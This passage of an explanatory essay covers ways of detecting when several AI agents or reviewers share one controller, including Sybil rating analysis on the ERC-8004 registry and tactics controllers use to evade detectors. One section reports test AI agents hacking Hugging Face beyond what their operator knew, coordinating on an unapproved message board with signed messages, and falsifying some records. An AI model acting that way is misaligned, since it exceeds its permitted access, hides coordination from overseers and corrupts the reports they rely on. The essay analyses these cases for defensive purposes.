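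Even when certifiers or registries don't use witnessed logs, software can check whether they contradict one another. *Agent Discovery Corroboration* (Chandra, 2026), a draft written for the IETF, sets out a procedure for agent registries. A program queries each registry about an agent, if possible from several countries or networks, and compares the answers. It reports an omission if one registry lists the agent and another returns that it doesn't exist, and a contradiction if a single registry gives different answers to queries from different places.

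Much of the draft is about avoiding mistakes in counting. If a registry fails to answer, the program leaves it out of the comparison rather than treating the missing answer as a denial that the agent exists. Answers from the same registry in Germany and the United States count as one source. With fewer than two usable answers, the program must report "INSUFFICIENT" rather than agreement. It marks a disagreement as suspected at first and confirms it only if it lasts longer than an update normally takes to spread. The program signs a record of every check, including those that found nothing wrong, because a record of disagreements alone couldn't prove that the checks had taken place.

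The company could adapt this to certifiers. If A reports that Second Look belongs to the friend and B reports that it belongs to the author, the company learns that the ownership is disputed without having to decide which certifier is more reliable. Agreement is harder to interpret. Chandra writes that corroboration among several sources "is worth exactly the independence among them", and that the procedure "cannot manufacture diversity". Three registries that copy the same feed will agree even when the feed is wrong.

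The operator of the comparison program could sign a false record. Chandra advises anyone who needs high assurance to "corroborate the corroborator" by comparing the records of several independent checkers. But the company would then need to know whether the checkers are independent, just as it did with the certifiers. It can instead run the program itself, since the procedure doesn't need the registries' cooperation.

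### How privacy systems find independent servers

Designers of privacy systems have faced the same question, because many of their methods need two servers whose operators will not share data. Prio, a system for collecting statistics, is one example. Suppose the servers keep only the remainder after dividing by 100. To report that its user answered yes, which counts as 1, a browser picks a random number, say 37, and sends 37 to one server and 64 to the other, because they add up to 101, which leaves 1. Each server adds up the numbers it gets from all users, and the two totals together give the number of people who said yes. Neither operator can work out anyone's answer from one server's data, but a person who ran both servers could read every answer.

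In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) observe that many academic papers assume such servers exist. They looked at how organisations had found them in practice.

| System in 2022 | Who kept the parts separate |
|---|---|
| Firefox usage statistics | Firefox and ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt |
| Covid-19 exposure statistics | ISRG and the US National Institutes of Health |
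| Divvi Up, a statistics service | ISRG and whichever organisation builds the application |
| Oblivious DNS, which hides who looks up a web address | Network firms such as Equinix, separate from the firms that answer the lookups |

In each case, the separation came from known organisations agreeing to run different parts. Testing and fixing software was harder across two organisations with different release schedules. Meta, which ran a related system with its advertisers, reported that adding a new advertiser took months at first. ISRG appears in three of the four rows, which saves others from having to find a partner, but a break-in at ISRG could affect several systems at once.

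Some shortcuts give only the appearance of separation. A developer could put one server on each of two clouds, but anyone who stole the developer's passwords could get into both. Dauterman and colleagues found companies that split customers' cryptocurrency keys among several secure devices but installed and maintained all the devices themselves. Customers could not check the arrangement and had to trust that the company had set the devices up honestly.

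Dauterman and colleagues accept that it is "impossible to bootstrap trust out of nothing". They propose letting users audit a system instead of arranging for independent operators. Each server runs published code inside attested hardware, preferably from different manufacturers, and logs every version it has run, so users can detect a server that runs different code. This gives only limited protection against a malicious developer who can still issue updates, and it is vulnerable to any weaknesses in the hardware.

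Unlike the company, Firefox approached ISRG itself, so it never had to decide whether two strangers who turned up together were connected. A company could likewise choose its reviewers from a list instead of accepting the ones the package's author offers. If the list has 50 reviewers and the author secretly runs two, a random choice of two has a 1 in 1,225 chance of picking both. If he runs ten, the chance that both reviewers are his rises to about 1 in 27, so the company has to make it difficult for one person to join the list many times.

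## Evidence from behaviour, payments and shared infrastructure

Whoever keeps a list of reviewers can also watch them for signs that two are connected. The one-controller argument assumes that the company sees only what X and Y choose to send, but their traffic crosses other people's networks, their payments go through a bank or a public blockchain, and they probably review packages for other customers too. The package's author may have hidden that he owns both agents but still paid for them from one account.

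### What an observer can compare

Strangers can match on any item in this table, and a careful controller can avoid a match on any of them.

| What matches | An innocent cause | How a common controller avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Both operators bought currency at the same exchange | Pays for each agent from an unrelated account |
| Timing | Both agents react to the same event, such as a new release | Adds random delays |
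| Hosting | Both operators rent from one provider | Rents from two providers |
| Writing style | Both operators started from the same template | Has a model reword one agent's text |
| Model | Both operators chose a popular model | Uses a different model for each agent |
| Who rates whom | Two specialists in a small field keep rating the same agents | Has each agent rate mostly strangers |

A match is better evidence if independent operators rarely produce it by chance. Suppose X and Y each go offline for one random hour a month. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the chance that they go offline in the same hour is one in 720, and the chance that this happens three months in a row is about one in 373 million. Three matches in a row would be overwhelming evidence of a connection, unless both operators rent from a host that does its maintenance on the first Sunday of every month, in which case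 the outages would match every time.

The company can see the internet address each agent connects from and look up which provider holds it. Two agents that use the same large cloud provider may have nothing else in common. A shared address is more suspicious, but an agent-hosting platform may send all its customers' traffic through one address.

A model fingerprint is a pattern in an agent's output that helps identify the underlying model. Models differ in the words they use most, their formatting and their answers to odd questions. A program trained on samples from several models can often identify which one wrote a new text, though short or heavily edited texts are harder to attribute.

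Even a program that never made a mistake would reveal little about operators. If four models had 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the reviewing market, two unrelated reviewers would use the same one with probability

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

If a controller uses one model for both agents, their models always match. Independently run agents match with probability 0.30, so a match multiplies the odds of common control by 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.3. If 2 percent of all pairs are under common control, about 6 percent of matching pairs are. A mismatch rules out only controllers who use a single model.

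Writing style is even weaker evidence of common control, because unrelated operators who use the same model will get similar prose from it. Bara's theorem, that one cannot tell from reports alone whether they share a source, also applies to the style of the reports.

### Ratings on the ERC-8004 registry

Public blockchains are a good place to try these comparisons because anyone can read every payment. ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar chains, defines separate registries for identities, ratings from clients, and independent checks of an agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three chains, from the standard's launch there in late January and early February 2026 until 13 May. The researchers found no working version of the registry for independent checks.

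| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain (BSC) | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BSC and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

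Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by tracing who first funded their wallets, or blockchain accounts. A new wallet is empty, and its owner needs some of the chain's currency to pay the fee for posting a rating. Someone has to send the first coins, and the chain records the sender. The study traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on back to a root. If wallet A was the first to fund B, and B was the first to fund C, then B and C both belong to A's group. The researchers applied the same rule across chains, so a wallet that funded one reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base connected the two. They left out first funders that were smart contracts, which are programs that hold and send money automatically.

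They then examined how some of the groups behaved. On Ethereum, nine wallets with one funder posted 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89 percent of these were scores of 100. To measure such repetition, the researchers calculated

1 − (number of different reviewer–agent pairs ÷ number of ratings)

which was 0.70 for this group. That means there were 27 different pairs. Nine reviewers and three agents can't form more than 27, so every wallet must have rated every agent, on average more than three times.

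A group of 80 wallets on Base showed even stronger signs of common control. One account had funded them all through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The usual rule would have missed this link because the immediate funder was a contract, but the researchers could trace the payments to the account that had operated it.

The largest group, on BSC, is harder to interpret. Twenty wallets with one funder posted 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and most were scores of 70. That seems low for someone trying to promote their own agents. Where BSC agents had both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones usually raised the agents' scores. The wallets may well have had one controller, but it could have been a rating service that openly posts automatic scores. The funding trail is therefore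 evidence of common control but not of fraud.

### Why the ban on rating your own agent fails

ERC-8004's one rule against self-promotion is that the registry rejects ratings from the agent's registered owner and from accounts the owner has authorised to manage the agent. The software enforces this by comparing addresses. An owner can get around the rule by creating a new wallet, sending it a few cents and posting the rating from there, because the registry has no record of who holds the new wallet's key.

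One false rating may be enough. The registry's own summary is a plain average, and the registry accepts scores of almost any size. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, anyone can move the average to a chosen value t with a single rating of

v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. For the typical agent, a single rating could move the score across a threshold of 90, so the median cost of faking a reputation was the cost of one rating, which was $0.0027 on Base. Agents on Base with identifiable income had received a median of $0.70 in payments, about 259 times as much.

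Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or a trimmed average, limiting scores to a fixed range, and capping the influence of each reviewer. These changes would stop a single extreme score from deciding the result, but they wouldn't stop an attacker with many wallets. To outvote 1,552 honest ratings under a median, he would need 1,553 wallets with one rating each. At Base's prices the ratings would cost

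1,553 × $0.0027 = $4.19

plus whatever he spent on setting up the wallets.

The paper also suggests extending the ban from the owner's address to every wallet in the owner's funding group. This would catch an owner who funds his reviewers directly, but an owner could avoid it by buying currency at several exchanges and having each one send coins to a different wallet.

Requiring proof of purchase might make false ratings more expensive, if somebody checked the proof. Reviewers can attach such proof, but the registry doesn't verify it. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6 percent of the ratings that came with a claimed payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Only 6.2 percent of Base reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents normally use.

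Real payments can also be staged, because a controller can pay himself. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), in a version with data to 1 September 2026, examined payments on Base made through x402, the payment standard behind World's AgentKit. About 80 percent of the recorded volume moved on one day, 4 December 2025. Much of it came from $9,997 that passed from wallet to wallet, roughly halving at each step, so at least 42 percent of the day's volume was the same money counted again. The chain doesn't show who owned the wallets, but a company that took this volume as a sign of many real customers would have been badly misled.

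### What the flags cannot confirm

The researchers couldn't measure how often the flags are right because they had no wallets whose controllers were already known, and for ethical reasons they didn't try to link addresses to real people. The 73.5 percent figure is therefore the share of Ethereum reviewers whose money traced back to a shared root. The share who had a common controller could be higher or lower.

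It could be lower because of exchanges. When someone buys currency at an exchange and withdraws it to a new wallet, the exchange is that wallet's first funder, as it is for the wallets of thousands of strangers. The researchers excluded smart contracts, but an exchange can send withdrawals from an ordinary wallet, and they don't mention excluding those. Tracing the money back through several wallets makes this problem more likely, since a long enough trail may end at an exchange.

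Platforms that set up agents for their customers create similar links. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Anyone who looked only at the registrations would have attributed all of the identities to one owner. Xiong and colleagues point out that a platform can register many agents without operating them.

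The true share could also be higher, because the method misses any controller who funds his wallets separately. On BSC, the top 1 percent of wallets owned only 12 percent of the agents, so ownership looked widely spread. But one description, of a trading agent with "on-chain reputation", appeared on 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BSC. The shared text and separate wallets don't show whether thousands of people used the same launch tool or a few people used thousands of wallets. *Web3 x AI Agents* finds the pattern of one agent per wallet consistent with people collecting free tokens under many addresses, in which case ownership was less widely spread than it looked.

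Counting the addresses that write ratings is easier than finding out who controls them. By September the registries on all chains held 505,567 ratings from 21,872 addresses, and one address had written every rating on the Gnosis chain. A company that relied on Gnosis ratings could learn this in a minute and ignore them. If the same person had used a hundred addresses, the company would have had to trace the addresses' funding to discover that one person controlled them.

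Tor's relay families, which are groups of relays whose operators have declared a connection, could help test methods that compare timing and hosting. A researcher could run a detector on these relays and count how many connected pairs it misses. The result would apply to operators who aren't hiding their connection, and the detector would probably do worse on those who are. To measure false alarms, the researcher would also need relays known from other evidence to have separate operators.

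### One operator, about 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's own records provided the kind of answer that the registry study lacked. They showed that OpenAI ran the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI claimed responsibility on 21 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not known what they were doing.

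OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on a message board OpenAI had not approved, and found that about 700 took part in the attack. They date the start of the attack to 11 July, while Fortune puts the first entry on 9 July, so OpenAI took 10 to 12 days to say publicly that the agents were its own.

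Several of the signals in the table above would have misled an observer who saw only the board. The agents chose their own names. The test they came from used several models, so even perfect model fingerprints might have suggested more than one operator.

Some agents apparently had their own keys too. The LessWrong post *The agents used better integrity primitives* reports that the board had no way to check who had written a message, so some agents published public keys and signed important instructions. It counts at least 19 agents with keys and 429 signed messages, but these figures deserve less confidence than the investigators' count of agents because they come from a forum post. If the figures are right, an observer who treated each key as a separate operator would have counted at least 19 operators when there was one.

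The case also exposes a weakness in signed declarations of independence, which is that an operator can declare only what it knows. OpenAI says it intends most of its agents to stay isolated from one another, and before the investigation it might honestly have said that these agents were not working together. An operator's records may also have gaps. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification by agents in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

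### How often a flag is right

Suppose a registry has a detector that flags 90 percent of pairs under common control and only 5 percent of independent pairs, both very good rates for methods like these. If 2 percent of all pairs are under common control, the results for 10,000 pairs would be as follows.

| | Common control | Independent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
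| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 pairs the detector flags, 180 (27 percent) are under common control. The rest are independent, because independent pairs are so much more common that the 5 percent flagged by mistake outnumber all the pairs under common control. Of the 9,330 pairs the detector doesn't flag, 20 (about 0.2 percent) are under common control.

The results depend heavily on the starting figure. Two percent might suit two reviewers whom the company picked from a large pool, but the company should start higher if the package's author proposed them. At 10 percent, the figure in the earlier examples, two in three flagged pairs would be under common control, as would about 1.2 percent of unflagged pairs.

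A company that can easily find another reviewer should replace one member of any flagged pair. It will lose 5 percent of the honest pairs and avoid most of the bad ones. A registry that wants to expel people needs much better evidence, because 73 of every 100 pairs it expelled on the flag alone would have done nothing wrong. The registry could use the flag to decide which operators to ask for bank records or a full ownership chain.

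Combining two signals helps if they are unrelated. Suppose funding and timing each have the accuracy given above. A match on one multiplies the odds of common control by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. A match on both multiplies them by 18 × 18 = 324, which raises the probability of common control from 2 percent to about 87 percent. But one innocent cause can produce both matches. Suppose 1 percent of independent pairs are customers of a platform that pays their fees and runs their agents on a single schedule, so they always match on both signals. If each signal's overall false-alarm rate is still 5 percent, a double match raises the probability of common control to only about 59 percent.

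All these figures assume that controllers behave as they did when the detector was tested. Some controllers could learn what it looks for and change their habits until it flags their agents no more often than it flags honest pairs.

| Controllers who adapt | A flag is right | Unflagged pairs under common control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 0.2% |
| Half | 16% | 1.1% |
| All | 2% | 2% |

If all of them adapt, the detector is useless, because flagged pairs are no more likely than unflagged pairs to be under common control. The company might not notice, because the detector would still flag about 500 pairs in every 10,000.

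The package's author has a strong reason to adapt, and separate funding, hosting and models would cost him little compared with the $5,000 he hopes to gain. A registry could make this harder by keeping its methods secret, but then an honest reviewer couldn't see why he had been flagged or show that an exchange had caused the match. Xiong and colleagues have published their method in full, so anyone who now sets up false reviewers on ERC-8004 can read it first, and it may catch fewer of them.
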